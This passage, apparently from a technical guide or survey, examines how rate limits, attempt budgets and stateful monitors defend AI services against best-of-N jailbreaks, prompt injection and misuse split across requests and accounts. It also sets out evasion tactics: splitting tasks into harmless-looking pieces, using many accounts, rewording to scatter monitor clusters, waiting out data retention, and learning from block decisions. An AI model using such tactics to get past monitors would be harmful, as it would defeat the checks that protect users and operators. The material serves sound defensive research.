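*N* is the total number of attempts, but a rate limit restricts only how many fit into a period. With 100 attempts a day, the attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding by the end of the first day and a 63% chance by the end of the tenth, so a rate limit alone only delays this attacker. To keep the chance low, the application needs a budget that doesn't refill, or refills very slowly, or it needs somebody to act on the failed attempts before the ten days are over.

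Setting an attempt budget also requires an estimate of *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. After *n* failures and no successes, the upper 95% confidence limit on *p* is about 3/*n*. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection. By this rule, its *p* could still be as high as 0.05%, which would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 2,000 more attempts of the same kind. Willison warns that somebody with a more sophisticated approach might get through, and no count of past failures can rule that out.

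### When some requests are harder than others

A single *p* is rarely realistic, because a model may comply often with one harmful request and hardly ever with another. The success rate over a set of requests is therefore the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> over their different values of *p*, which can be far below the figure for a uniform *p*. Suppose that one request in ten has a *p* of 1% and the model never answers the other nine. The average *p* is again 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts succeed on only 10% of requests, rather than the 63% for a uniform *p*. The attacker soon succeeds on the easy requests, and further attempts on the rest are wasted.

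Tests of prompt injection show the same flattening. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (2025), strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A uniform *p* of 4.7% would give 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that, in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts, so an attempt budget that is reasonable for one use of a model may be far too large for another.

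How much an operator gains from a tighter cap depends on how fast the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts, *N*. For *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues sent several models up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests. Their success rate against GPT-4o reached 89%. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, so lowering the cap from 10,000 to 100 would have cut the success rate by only about half. A hundred attempts on GPT-4o cost $9. The models are old, but later work has continued to focus on the shape of this curve.

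Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate, ASR, roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = *aN*<sup>−*b*</sup>,

where *a* and *b* are constants that differ between models. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the text results after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. If this held generally, a company could run a small test and calculate how its model would fare against a much larger attack.

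The power law is surprising because, for any single request, the chance that every attempt fails, (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law to the mixture of requests. If enough requests have a tiny *p*, they keep the average failure rate up long after the failure rates for other requests have fallen. One small Llama model had no such group of very hard requests, and its results did not follow a power law.

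Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method. They assume that the values of *p* follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the share of requests that still resist is then proportional to *N*<sup>−α</sup>, where α depends on how many very hard requests there are. If an operator has measured the success rate after *n* attempts, the forecast for *N* attempts is

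ASR(*N*) = 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)<sup>α</sup>.

If all of the first 100 attempts fail for 60% of requests and α is 0.3, for example, all of the first 1,000 should fail for about 30%. In Feng and colleagues' tests, forecasts from 100 attempts differed from the true success rate at 1,000 by 1.66 percentage points on average. As in He and colleagues' tests, an attack that was more successful at first could be less successful after more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variations of a request initially had a lower success rate than a more elaborate method but overtook it by the 15th attempt.

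### Does the exponent stay fixed?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law itself. Biroli attacked five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly using 400 harmful prompts, and in the longest runs made 10,000 attempts per prompt on two of the models. A power law requires the exponent to be constant when the number of attempts is large, but in the main comparison it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at between 100 and 1,000. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of prompts that still fail by about a fifth if the exponent is 0.1, and by 99% if it is 2.

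Biroli explains this with a different distribution of prompt difficulty. Each prompt has a barrier *E*, and an attempt succeeds with an average probability of e<sup>−*E*</sup>. The barriers follow a bell curve, which makes extremely hard prompts rarer than under a Beta distribution. As *N* grows, fewer prompts are hard enough to slow the rise in the average success rate, so the exponent keeps rising. Biroli fitted both models to results from up to 100 attempts and extended them to 10,000. The new model's estimate of the share of resisting prompts was off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with between 1.7 and 2 for the model of Feng and colleagues.

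Earlier work reported that success switches to exponential growth at high *N*. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. Once attacks have succeeded on every prompt but the hardest, the curve describes only that prompt, whose failure rate falls exponentially. With a larger test set, the switch happens at a higher *N*.

The evidence from these small models is good, but the experiments don't closely match attacks on a deployed service. Most of them added noise to the numbers inside the model that represent the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do. A check that changed the text instead gave the same pattern. The automated judge was also lenient. On one model, human readers found only 14% of the answers it had marked as unsafe to be harmful. With a stricter judge, Biroli's forecasts were still better than the power law's. The forecasting model doesn't describe attackers who learn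 from each failure and adjust their next attempt.

I would expect the drift to matter most for poorly protected models.

In Biroli's formula, the exponent depends on *N* multiplied by the typical chance of success per attempt. If that chance is 2%, a cap of 1,000 attempts is far along the curve, where nearly every prompt has already succeeded at least once. If a dedicated guard has reduced the chance to one in 50,000, the same cap is at the very start of the curve, where both models predict few successes. An operator who extends a small test with a fixed exponent may underestimate a large attack. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues noticed this error in their own forecasts, which were too low for the models that were eventually jailbroken most often. It is safer to test with as many attempts as the service will allow.

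Other controls also affect how many attempts an attack needs. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random variations alone, but only 274 when they added a many-shot jailbreak, which relies on a long input. The same attempt budget therefore gives more protection if the application blocks such inputs.

### Counting flags instead of requests

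The automated search by Davies and colleagues took 660,000 to 800,000 queries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) notes that repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts banned. At a cap of 1,000 requests a day per account, 660,000 queries would take one account 660 days, but 22 accounts could finish in 30.

An attempt budget restricts the same search much more than a rate limit does. Suppose the application suspends an account after ten flags in a month, and the guard flags half of the search's requests. Each account then lasts about 20 requests, and the attacker needs 33,000 accounts instead of 22. If the guard flags only one request in ten, the attacker still needs 6,600. Over a month, the attempt budget would be looser than the rate limit only if the guard flagged fewer than one in 3,000 of the attacker's requests.

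Ordinary users trigger flags too, so the budget can't be too small. If the guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, someone who sends 50 a day will get an average of 1.5 flags a month. If the errors are independent, about 2% of such users would reach five flags in a month, but only about four in a million would reach ten. A customer who sends 1,000 requests a day would average 30 flags a month and almost certainly lose the account. For heavy users, the application should therefore consider the share of requests flagged as well as the number.

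The guard's errors are not really independent, either, because a nurse who asks about overdoses or a security engineer who asks about malware may set it off repeatedly for the same innocent reason. A sensible budget first slows the account, then sends it to a human reviewer, and suspends it only if the reviewer finds no good explanation. Requests rejected for volume alone should not count against the budget, because they are not evidence of harmful intent.

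An attempt budget makes a good guard more effective but can't replace one. Even a limit of ten flags is too high if attacks on the model succeed easily. The most efficient search that He and colleagues tested, on models without dedicated guards, needed 3.9 calls on average.

Neither a rate limit nor an attempt budget catches a task that the attacker has split into five harmless-looking requests. Even a cap of one request a day, which would make the service useless to a student, delays the robot builder by only four days. If a guard passes 97% of subtasks, as in Kothamasu and colleagues' experiment, and its errors are independent, all five subtasks get through unflagged 86% of the time, and one flag would still leave nine in the attempt budget.

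### What ordinary users pay

People don't spread their requests evenly. A student might send eight questions in a minute and then read for half an hour. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, in which case a short burst causes errors even if the total for the minute is low. A larger token bucket with the same refill rate allows these bursts with little loss of security, since an attacker who sends thousands of requests gains only a few extra at the start.

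A rate limit per network address combines the requests of everyone who shares that address. If 30 pupils in a school each send ten questions in five minutes, the application receives 60 requests a minute from a single address. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Can someone clarify the rate limits for the Gemini 2.5 Flash Image API*, a paying customer reported being locked out for 15 minutes after about 200 requests at roughly that rate. The error message gave the address as the cause, although Google's documented limits apply per project. This is one person's report, but a class locked out for 15 minutes would lose much of its lesson. An application with a login can avoid this by counting requests per user and keeping a looser address limit as a backstop.

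Batch jobs are large by design. Anthropic lets customers submit up to 100,000 requests in one batch, a hundred times the daily cap in the example above. All three providers set separate limits for batches. Application developers can do the same and offer batch processing only to customers they know. Because customers don't need batch results immediately, developers can also check a whole batch before releasing any of it.

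OpenAI may reject requests when traffic rises too quickly, even below the published limits. It advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A company can exceed that rate on the day it launches a popular product. The same jump on an account that has been quiet for months may mean that somebody has stolen its key, so it is worth investigating before the operator raises the limit.

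Hard stops do the most harm to long-running agents. An agent that reaches its cap halfway through moving a set of files may leave some in the old place and some in the new. OWASP recommends that agents end cleanly when they reach a hard limit, with a record and an alert. Retries make the problem worse because OpenAI's software libraries automatically resend some rejected requests, and if the developer's own program does so too, the attempts multiply. A limit for agents should therefore leave room for ordinary errors, and the agent should be told how much of its allowance is left before it begins a step that can't be safely interrupted.

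OWASP makes exceptions for services where rejecting a request could cause harm, such as emergency dispatch, medical triage and security monitoring that has to examine all traffic. For other services, it advises operators to base their thresholds on records of actual use. In a service with 100,000 daily users, a cap that 99.9% never reach still affects 100 people a day. Reviewing those cases at five minutes each takes one person a full working day. An operator without that much staff time needs a higher cap, or an automatic response mild enough to be acceptable even if most of the users it affects have done nothing wrong.

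## Judging requests together, within a conversation and across sessions

To catch the robot builder, a monitor needs a record of what users asked, a way to choose which earlier requests to compare with the new one, and a judge that decides what the requests would accomplish together. Choosing is easy within one conversation because the monitor can read all of it. It becomes the hard part when the monitor covers months of sessions, or all the accounts of a service, because there is far too much text to read in full.

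### Rereading the conversation

The simplest stateful monitor is a language model that rereads the whole conversation and gives it a suspicion score whenever a message arrives. If the score reaches a threshold, the application stops the conversation or alerts someone. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed this sequential monitor in 2025, along with DecomposedHarm, a collection of tasks split into harmless-looking steps.

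Pramod and colleagues tested the idea on the collection's agent tasks, 582 harmful and 583 harmless. The collection contains only the users' requests, so they had the open model Gemma 4 write the agent's replies and invent the results of its tool calls. They compared monitors at thresholds that flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations. A stateless monitor, which saw only the agent's latest message, caught 35% to 90% of the attacks, depending on which of nine models it used. The sequential monitor caught 88% to 98%.

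A 90% detection rate is surprisingly high for a monitor that sees one step at a time, given that the guards in Kothamasu and colleagues' experiment labelled 97% of subtasks harmless. Part of the explanation is probably how Pramod and colleagues built their conversations. Gemma wrote the agent's side with access to the goal of each attack, and the agent sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked for the decisive step. Real attacks may contain fewer clues, which would lower both monitors' detection rates.

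A false alarm rate of 10% is also far too high for automatic blocking. In a service with 10,000 conversations a day, ten of them attacks, the monitor would flag nine or ten of the attacks and about 1,000 harmless conversations. Tightening the threshold is not always possible. Most of the main monitors running on Gemma gave the highest score to so many harmless conversations that no usable threshold kept false alarms to 2% or less.

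When Pramod and colleagues inserted harmless requests at random into about half the gaps between harmful steps, detection fell by only one to five percentage points. Keeping the tone polite may hide an attack better than adding unrelated requests. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences that screen a model's input, reports that a sequential monitor caught only 12% of successful role-play attacks in which every turn was polite, while it flagged 15% of clean conversations.

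Rereading the conversation at every turn takes a lot of computation, for the same reason that resending the history does. Over 40 messages of equal length, a sequential monitor reads 820 messages' worth of text, while a stateless one reads 40. Caching text the monitor has already processed reduces the computation, as does checking only when the agent is about to act. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, asking the monitors to reason step by step multiplied the text they wrote by between 38 and 113, but improved accuracy only slightly on Gemma and reduced it slightly on another model.

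The monitors also tended to flag attacks early. Gemma, used as the monitor, first flagged more than half of the attacks before the agent had committed to anything harmful. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags from several monitors and found that 18 were for preparatory steps, such as looking up a person's public details. Flagging an attacker early is useful, but an innocent user's conversation could look the same at that stage.

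An agent's monitor can be asked whether the latest action is harmful, instead of whether the tasks so far seem malicious. This made almost no difference on split-up tasks, but on prompt injection it took the Gemma monitor from chance level to near-perfect separation of harmful and harmless runs. The injected instruction is in the text whether or not the agent obeys it, so a monitor that judges only the text cannot tell the two cases apart.

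### Keeping an inventory for each user

A monitor that reads only one conversation has no access to the user's earlier requests once they open a new chat. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much this helps an attacker. They gave nine models the components of two harmful tasks in a single request, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. The models supplied at least half of what the attacker needed in 18.7% of runs with a single request, 26% with several turns and 37.4% with separate sessions. The effect varied between models, and splitting made no meaningful difference for two.

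Their detector, also called Magnet, keeps a checklist for each user. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. A language model then reads the assistant's answers from each session, ignoring the user's stated purpose, and marks the components they supplied. If a robot needs a battery, a motor, a sensor and a frame, Monday's session might be marked 1000 for the battery and Tuesday's 0100 for the motor. Magnet combines these into 1100, keeping every mark from earlier sessions. It flags the user when the marks cover a chosen fraction of an attack's list.

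On 336 test cases, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks. A second, which judged the user's 20 most suspicious messages together, caught 72.0%. Magnet caught 75.0%, and about 95% of its flags were correct. A three-point lead is small in a test of this size, but Magnet's detection rate fell less when Isak and Dressman added copies of one attack session until there were 25. It dropped from 73% to 66%, while the 20-message detector's dropped from 59% to 43% because the copies crowded out the other evidence.

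An engineering student's questions about batteries, motors and sensors over a term match the same checklist as the robot builder's. The harmless cases in the test were ordinary chats and failed attacks, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how Magnet would handle such students. Magnet also depends on experts having already broken the attack into parts, and on the attacker using only one account.

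### Finding requests that share a purpose

Liao and colleagues use a method they call retrieve-then-classify, which doesn't rely on a checklist. For each new request, their system searches a bank of past requests for others that might serve the same purpose, then gives them all to a guard along with the new one.

The search uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a small model computes from texts. Ordinary embedding models give similar numbers to texts on similar subjects, so searching with the robot builder's motor question would return other motor questions, mostly from students. But the guard needs the battery and sensor questions from the same project.

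Liao and colleagues therefore retrained a general embedding model with 22 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Their training data included 1,548 split-up tasks, half of them harmful, another 600 harmful tasks, and three rewordings of each request in the main set. At each training step, they drew a batch of *B* tasks and took two requests, *x*<sub>i</sub> and *x*′<sub>i</sub>, from each task *i*. Training reduces the loss

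*L* = −(1/*B*) Σ<sub>i</sub> log[exp(*s*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*′<sub>i</sub>)/τ) / *Z*<sub>i</sub>].

Here *s* is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. *Z*<sub>i</sub> is the sum of the same exponential over the true pair and every pair that joins *x*<sub>i</sub> or *x*′<sub>i</sub> to a request from another task in the batch. The loss is small only when two requests from the same task, even on different subjects, are much closer to each other than to requests from other tasks.

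On unfamiliar tasks with reworded requests, the retrained model's ten nearest matches contained on average 65% of the other requests from the same task, compared with 53% before retraining and 59% for the best of the larger general models. The next table shows how well four guards then recognised harmful tasks. Recall is the share of requests from harmful tasks that the guard flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. For the last column, Liao and colleagues gave the guard five requests known to belong to the same task.

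| Guard | Recall, one match | Recall, five matches | Precision, five matches | Recall, five true matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.8% | 72.0% | 85.9% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 74.1% | 91.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.8% | 58.5% | 95.3% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 76.5% | 91.2% | 77.5% |

Perfect matches would add only one to four points, so most of the remaining misses are classification errors by the guards. Using a bigger guard, Qwen3-14B, did not help here because it flagged too little, even though its flags were correct more often.

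Half the tasks in this test were harmful, so precision was higher than it would be in real traffic, where attacks are rare. With Qwen3-8B as the guard, the precision figures correspond to false alarms on roughly 7% of harmless requests. At that rate, most flags in real traffic would be wrong.

The search itself remained accurate amid a large volume of unrelated text. When Liao and colleagues hid the test requests among 50,000 real chat messages, the nearest match still came from the right task about 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when they added five similar-sounding requests from other tasks for each search. Accuracy was lowest for harmful requests, at between 51% and 62% across the five search models they tried in the hardest setting. This harder setting is probably more realistic, because a popular service will have many similar requests on any subject.

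A model's refusals and partial answers can provide more evidence. In a separate experiment, Liao and colleagues split each of 600 harmful tasks into five neutral-sounding questions. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the questions outright and answered another 19.2% only in part. If these responses were independent, about 69% of the tasks would produce at least one refusal or partial answer. The partial answers still gave the attacker useful material, but a monitor could collect them as weak signs of misuse.

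### Clustering the traffic of every account

Davis Brown, who led the biology test described earlier, has since worked on combining weak signs of misuse across all of a service's accounts while requests are still arriving. To test this approach, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) first built an attack, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, gave each of several GPT-5.2 agents a narrow task that sounded like ordinary engineering, then combined their results. It solved none of ten difficult hacking exercises alone and 37% to 40% with ten agents. Another model, GLM-5, solved 90% without help, so an attacker who had it would gain little from the scheme.

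Their online stateful monitor handles each request as follows:

1. A standard guard reads the request and its conversation, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into numbers. The monitor compares these with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of similar requests from any account.
3. If no centre is close enough, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest one and shifts that cluster's centre slightly.
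4. The cluster keeps a list of suspicious requests, sorted by score and without duplicates.
5. The monitor escalates the request if its own score is high, or if the cluster has built up enough evidence. For the latter, the *k* highest scores in the cluster must add up to more than a threshold, and at least *k* earlier entries must each exceed a minimum score.
6. A language model reads an escalated request together with the most suspicious entries from related clusters, and allows or refuses it. Its instructions give more weight to a pattern across several sessions than to repetition within one.

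Suppose *k* is 3, the minimum score is 0.3 and the monitor escalates when the sum exceeds 1.2. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.35, 0.45 and 0.4, which add up to exactly 1.2, so the monitor does not escalate. A fourth request scores 0.5. The top three scores now add up to 1.35, so the monitor escalates, although no request was alarming on its own. If each request had scored 0.02, as a question about motor torque might, the sum would have stayed far below the threshold. The monitor can therefore detect split-up misuse only if the individual requests look at least slightly suspicious.

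Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every past request, and the monitor rarely escalates. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests. The rest have to wait for the second model to process the evidence.

Brown and colleagues mixed the attacks into harmless coding and web-browsing conversations, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, their stateful monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard guard caught 75% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.7% of harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 66% of attacks and the standard guard caught 55%, and both wrongly refused something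 in 1.5% of harmless conversations.

According to the paper's summary, the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The figures above don't show this clearly, because they compare the monitors at different false block rates, but they do show that the task gets harder. To catch about 85% of attacks, the stateful monitor wrongly refused about 3% of harmless conversations in the smaller stream and 4.3% in the larger one. The standard guard would have had to wrongly refuse 9% in the larger stream to catch as many. A real service may have many thousands of harmless conversations for each attack. Its users may also include security professionals, whose work looks more like an attack than the ordinary coding in this test does.

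The stateful monitor also stopped attacks about 30% earlier. In the larger stream, the paper's measure of slow detections fell from 37.2 harmful turns to 25.4. Brown and colleagues count a missed attack at its full length, so part of this gain comes from missing fewer attacks. An attacker can do damage in 25 turns, but the last stages of an intrusion are usually the most harmful.

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They knew how it worked and could see its scores and clusters live. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could spread one attack over several clusters and delay escalation, so Brown and colleagues made the monitor consult a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. The exercise also revealed an unplanned advantage against people searching for a jailbreak. They reuse variants of the same text, even when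 they switch accounts, so the monitor became more likely to catch them as the variants accumulated.

### Turning a score into a limit

None of these monitors is accurate enough to justify suspending an account on one flag, but a score can prompt responses other than allowing or blocking. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) proposes a score for each session that reflects how far the conversation has moved from its original subject, how much sensitive information it has gathered, and whether the model has begun to refuse less often. A high score can trigger a warning, extra steps for the user, logging or a stricter set of rules.

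The same score can set a user's rate limit or attempt budget. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and a monitor flags 80% of attackers' conversations and 4% of harmless ones. Each flag then multiplies the odds that the account is an attacker's by 80/4 = 20. The odds start at 1 to 999, and become 20 to 999 after one flag, 400 to 999 after two and 8,000 to 999 after three. An operator could match its response to these odds:

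| Flagged conversations | Chance that the account is an attacker's | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | Normal limits |
| One | 2% | Lower rate limit; a more capable monitor reads the next requests |
| Two | 29% | Human review; risky agent actions wait for approval |
| Three | 89% | Suspension, unless the reviewer finds a good explanation |

The calculation assumes that the flags are independent, but as with attempt budgets, they often are not, so the table includes a person in the decision. Flags should also expire, because in tests of the online monitor, ambiguous examples that stayed in its memory too long caused many false alarms.

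Like any delay, a lower rate limit mainly hinders long attacks. An agent needs 25 minutes to take 25 harmful turns at one turn a minute, but about two hours at one turn every five minutes, which gives a reviewer time to step in. Against an attack as short as the robot builder's, the application must also reduce the capacity of the token bucket, or hold the next answer until a better monitor has read the earlier requests.

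Graded responses also need finely graded scores. When Pramod and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a sequential monitor, it gave one whole-number score per message. A threshold of 9 flagged 13.7% of harmless conversations, while a threshold of 10 flagged none of them but caught only 55% of attacks. Because the scores were whole numbers, no threshold could give a result between these two. For the models they ran themselves, they averaged five scores per message, which gives finer steps but takes more computing.

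Operators should also check what a score depends on. Mishra and colleagues found that in one public test set every attack had three user turns and every harmless conversation had one, so counting turns alone would have separated them perfectly. With nearly every model, the sequential monitor still flagged 82% to 99% of the conversations in which Pramod and colleagues' agent refused at the first harmful step, often because it treated the refusal as proof of bad intent. A refused request can reasonably count against an attempt budget, but the application should count it only once, even if the monitor also flags it.

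### What a stored history costs users

A monitor can compare a request only with requests that the service has kept. If the service deletes its records after 30 days, a robot builder who asks a question every 31 days never has more than one on record, and finishes five questions in 124 days. Keeping records for a year would put all five questions on record together, but the service would also hold a year of everyone else's questions, including those about illness, money and work. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access control and auditing among the problems an operator would have to solve before using their system, and describe it as an aid to monitoring, not a complete defence.

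The designs differ in how much data they need to keep. A sequential monitor needs only the current conversation. Magnet needs only a row of marks for each user, so an operator could delete the conversations sooner, but a reviewer would then have little evidence to check a flag against. Retrieve-then-classify needs the text of past requests because the guard reads them. The online monitor keeps excerpts of suspicious conversations, and its second model may read excerpts from several people's accounts to judge one person's request.

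Reviews can also intrude on users' privacy. At a false alarm rate of 4%, a service with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would send 400 of them for review, and a stranger might read each one. A second automatic check before human review would reduce the number that people read.

Wrongly merging unrelated users is a different kind of error, because each person's requests may be innocent. Liao and colleagues warn that their system could retrieve unrelated questions and combine them into what looks like a harmful plan. The online monitor has a similar weakness. If thirty students on a security course work on the same exercise, their requests fall into one cluster, and the second model has instructions to treat a pattern across sessions as strong evidence of misuse. Better clustering would group the students even more tightly. Sun and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell from a history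 of requests who will combine the answers.

An operator can limit the damage by treating evidence from other accounts differently from a user's own record. A suspicious cluster of accounts may justify checking a request more closely or delaying the answer. It should not use up the attempt budget of an account whose own requests are harmless, because a student could then lose access over what strangers asked.

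## When the attacker uses many accounts

Per-user limits depend on the service recognising which requests come from the same user. If the robot builder opens five accounts and asks one question from each, every account gets its own token bucket and attempt budget, and its history contains only one harmless question. In August 2026 Sun and colleagues worked out how well any monitor could do against an attacker whose accounts it cannot link, then tested real monitors in that situation.

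### Who asks and who combines the answers

A service can link requests by account, timing and other metadata, but it never sees who will pool the answers. Suppose one account asks about batteries, a second about motors and a third about sensors. All three might belong to the robot builder, or they might belong to three students who have never met. The service receives the same words from the same accounts in the same order either way, so any monitor makes the same decisions, even though a robot gets built only in the first case. Sun and colleagues prove that this still holds when the monitor uses anything the service computes from the requests, including draft answers, classifier scores and the model's internal activity.

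To find the most a monitor could achieve, they imagine an ideal defender with the complete history of requests, exact labels for the linkable groups, unlimited computing power and, optionally, exact knowledge of which capability each request provides. The only things it doesn't know are future requests and who will combine the answers. No real monitor with the same information can do better.

The ideal defender has difficulty with matched benign requests, in which innocent users ask for the same capability as the attacker. It never confuses unrelated requests, such as a torque question and a cake recipe.

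### One attempt per question

Suppose that for every robot builder, 30 students ask the battery question, 20 ask the torque question and 12 ask the sensor question. The builder needs all three answers, so the defender only has to withhold one, and withholding the sensor answer affects the fewest students. But the defender can't tell which of the 13 sensor questions is the builder's, so a rule that blocks it with probability *p* must block each student's with the same probability, and turns away 12*p* students on average.

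If the operator will accept turning away three students on average, the defender can toss a weighted coin. With probability 3/12 it blocks every sensor question, and otherwise it blocks none. The builder then succeeds 75% of the time, and no rule does better. The general result has the same form:

ASR = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

ASR is the lowest attack success rate that the ideal defender can guarantee for every protected task. *B* is the average number of matched benign requests the defender blocks during one attack. *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task, which equals the sum, across tasks, of the benign requests for each task's least requested piece.

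In Sun and colleagues' data, *D* is 1,998 out of 11,393 matched benign requests, so stopping every attack means blocking 17.5% of the benign requests. An operator willing to block only 1% of them can block about 114, and the attacker then succeeds 94% of the time.

### Why returning users help

That calculation assumes that innocent users, like the attacker, always use accounts new to the service. If they come back, the defender can use a novelty rule, which blocks the first request for a chosen piece from any new group and lets later ones through. In the most favourable case, all the students who ask about sensors share one stable university account. The rule blocks that account's first request and allows the rest, while the attacker's only request comes from a new account and fails. On Sun and colleagues' data, the rule then stops every attack and blocks 91 benign requests, one per task,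 or 0.8% of the total.

Real traffic presumably lies between these extremes. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned the benign requests to groups in 800 different ways. With at most 1% of matched requests blocked, the attacker's median success rate was 80%, and the middle 90% of results ran from 36% to 91%. How well a defence works can therefore depend heavily on customers' habits, even if the monitor stays the same.

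### What retries change

The novelty rule has an obvious weakness, which is that an account is no longer new on its second request. The defender can respond by blocking the retries too, but innocent users also retry, and each of their blocked attempts counts as another false block. If everyone makes up to *R* attempts, the best the ideal defender can do is

ASR = max(0, 1 − *b* / (*d*(*R* − (*R* − 1)*b*))).

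Here *b* is the share of matched benign requests that the defender blocks, counting retries, and *d* is the share it would have to block to stop every task if nobody retried. For the median random grouping, *d* is 0.0506. With *b* at 1% and one attempt, the fraction is 0.01/0.0506, or 0.198, so the attacker succeeds about 80% of the time. The denominator becomes 0.0506 × 1.99 with two attempts and 0.0506 × 15.85 with sixteen, which raises the attacker's success rate to 90% and 98.75%, respectively.

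The next table applies the formula to all three kinds of grouping, always with 1% of matched benign requests blocked.

| Attempts allowed | One stable benign group per piece (*d* = 0.0080) | Median random grouping (*d* = 0.0506) | Every benign user new (*d* = 0.1754) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | 37% | 90% | 97% |
| 16 | 92% | 98.75% | 99.6% |

Part of this collapse comes from how false blocks are counted. If the defender turns a student away sixteen times, that counts as sixteen false blocks, although only one person went without an answer. Sun and colleagues show that if the operator instead limits the share of users who never get an answer, the formula no longer depends on *R*. The attacker's success rate in the middle column then stays at 80% however often anyone retries. In the formula, innocent users also retry as many times as the attacker, but many students would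 probably give up sooner.

Retries have a second effect, which is worse for real monitors because they don't block every version of a request. If each of five necessary questions gets through 30% of the time, an attacker with one attempt at each succeeds 0.24% of the time. With ten attempts at each, the success rate is 87%. Each decision by the monitor also teaches the attacker something about which wording, timing or type of account gets through. The defender learns nothing comparable, because they can't tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or a student.

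Sun and colleagues tested this with Thompson sampling, a standard method that favours options that have worked before while still trying others. An attacker using this method, who saw only the service's decisions to allow or block, reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach.

### The experiment

Sun and colleagues began with 500 synthetic programming tasks that had a forbidden purpose, and used nine to develop the method. Each remaining task had to meet the three conditions for a decomposition attack given earlier, and the combined answers had to pass a test program. The guarded model was a commercial DeepSeek service, and the attacker's model was a local Qwen model with its refusals removed. This left 262 tasks, and the researchers kept the 91 in which every piece had at least ten benign alternatives. These 91 tasks require 365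 operations, meaning pieces of functionality with their own tests.

A language model wrote most of the 11,393 matched benign requests, setting each in an innocent context. Each request had to produce code that passed the same tests as the attacker's version. The researchers then rotated the attacker's role among the matching requests so that a monitor could not succeed by recognising a particular wording. They also mixed in hundreds of thousands of unrelated chat messages.

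A usable defence could block at most 1% of the matched benign requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones. Most of the 91 tasks were used to train the defences, set their thresholds and let the attacker practise, which left 21 for the main test. A second test used 23 tasks from families that were new to every defence. The table gives the results, in percent, for an attacker with one attempt.

| Defence | Main test: attack success | Main test: matched requests blocked | New families: attack success | New families: matched requests blocked |
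|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Stateless guard (Granite Guardian) | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| *TwinGate* | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clusters of similar requests, read by a judge | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Running summary, read by a judge | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Judge that also reads descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
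| Neutral record of capabilities, read by a judge | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Matching against the 365 known operations | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Exact list of operations, pooled over all accounts | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

On the main test, the running summary was the best defence within both caps, and it stopped 2.4% of attacks. On new families it stopped nearly all attacks, but only by blocking almost two thirds of the matched benign requests. In the version of the second test with the most benign traffic, every defence within the caps let through at least 99.4% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them on the second.

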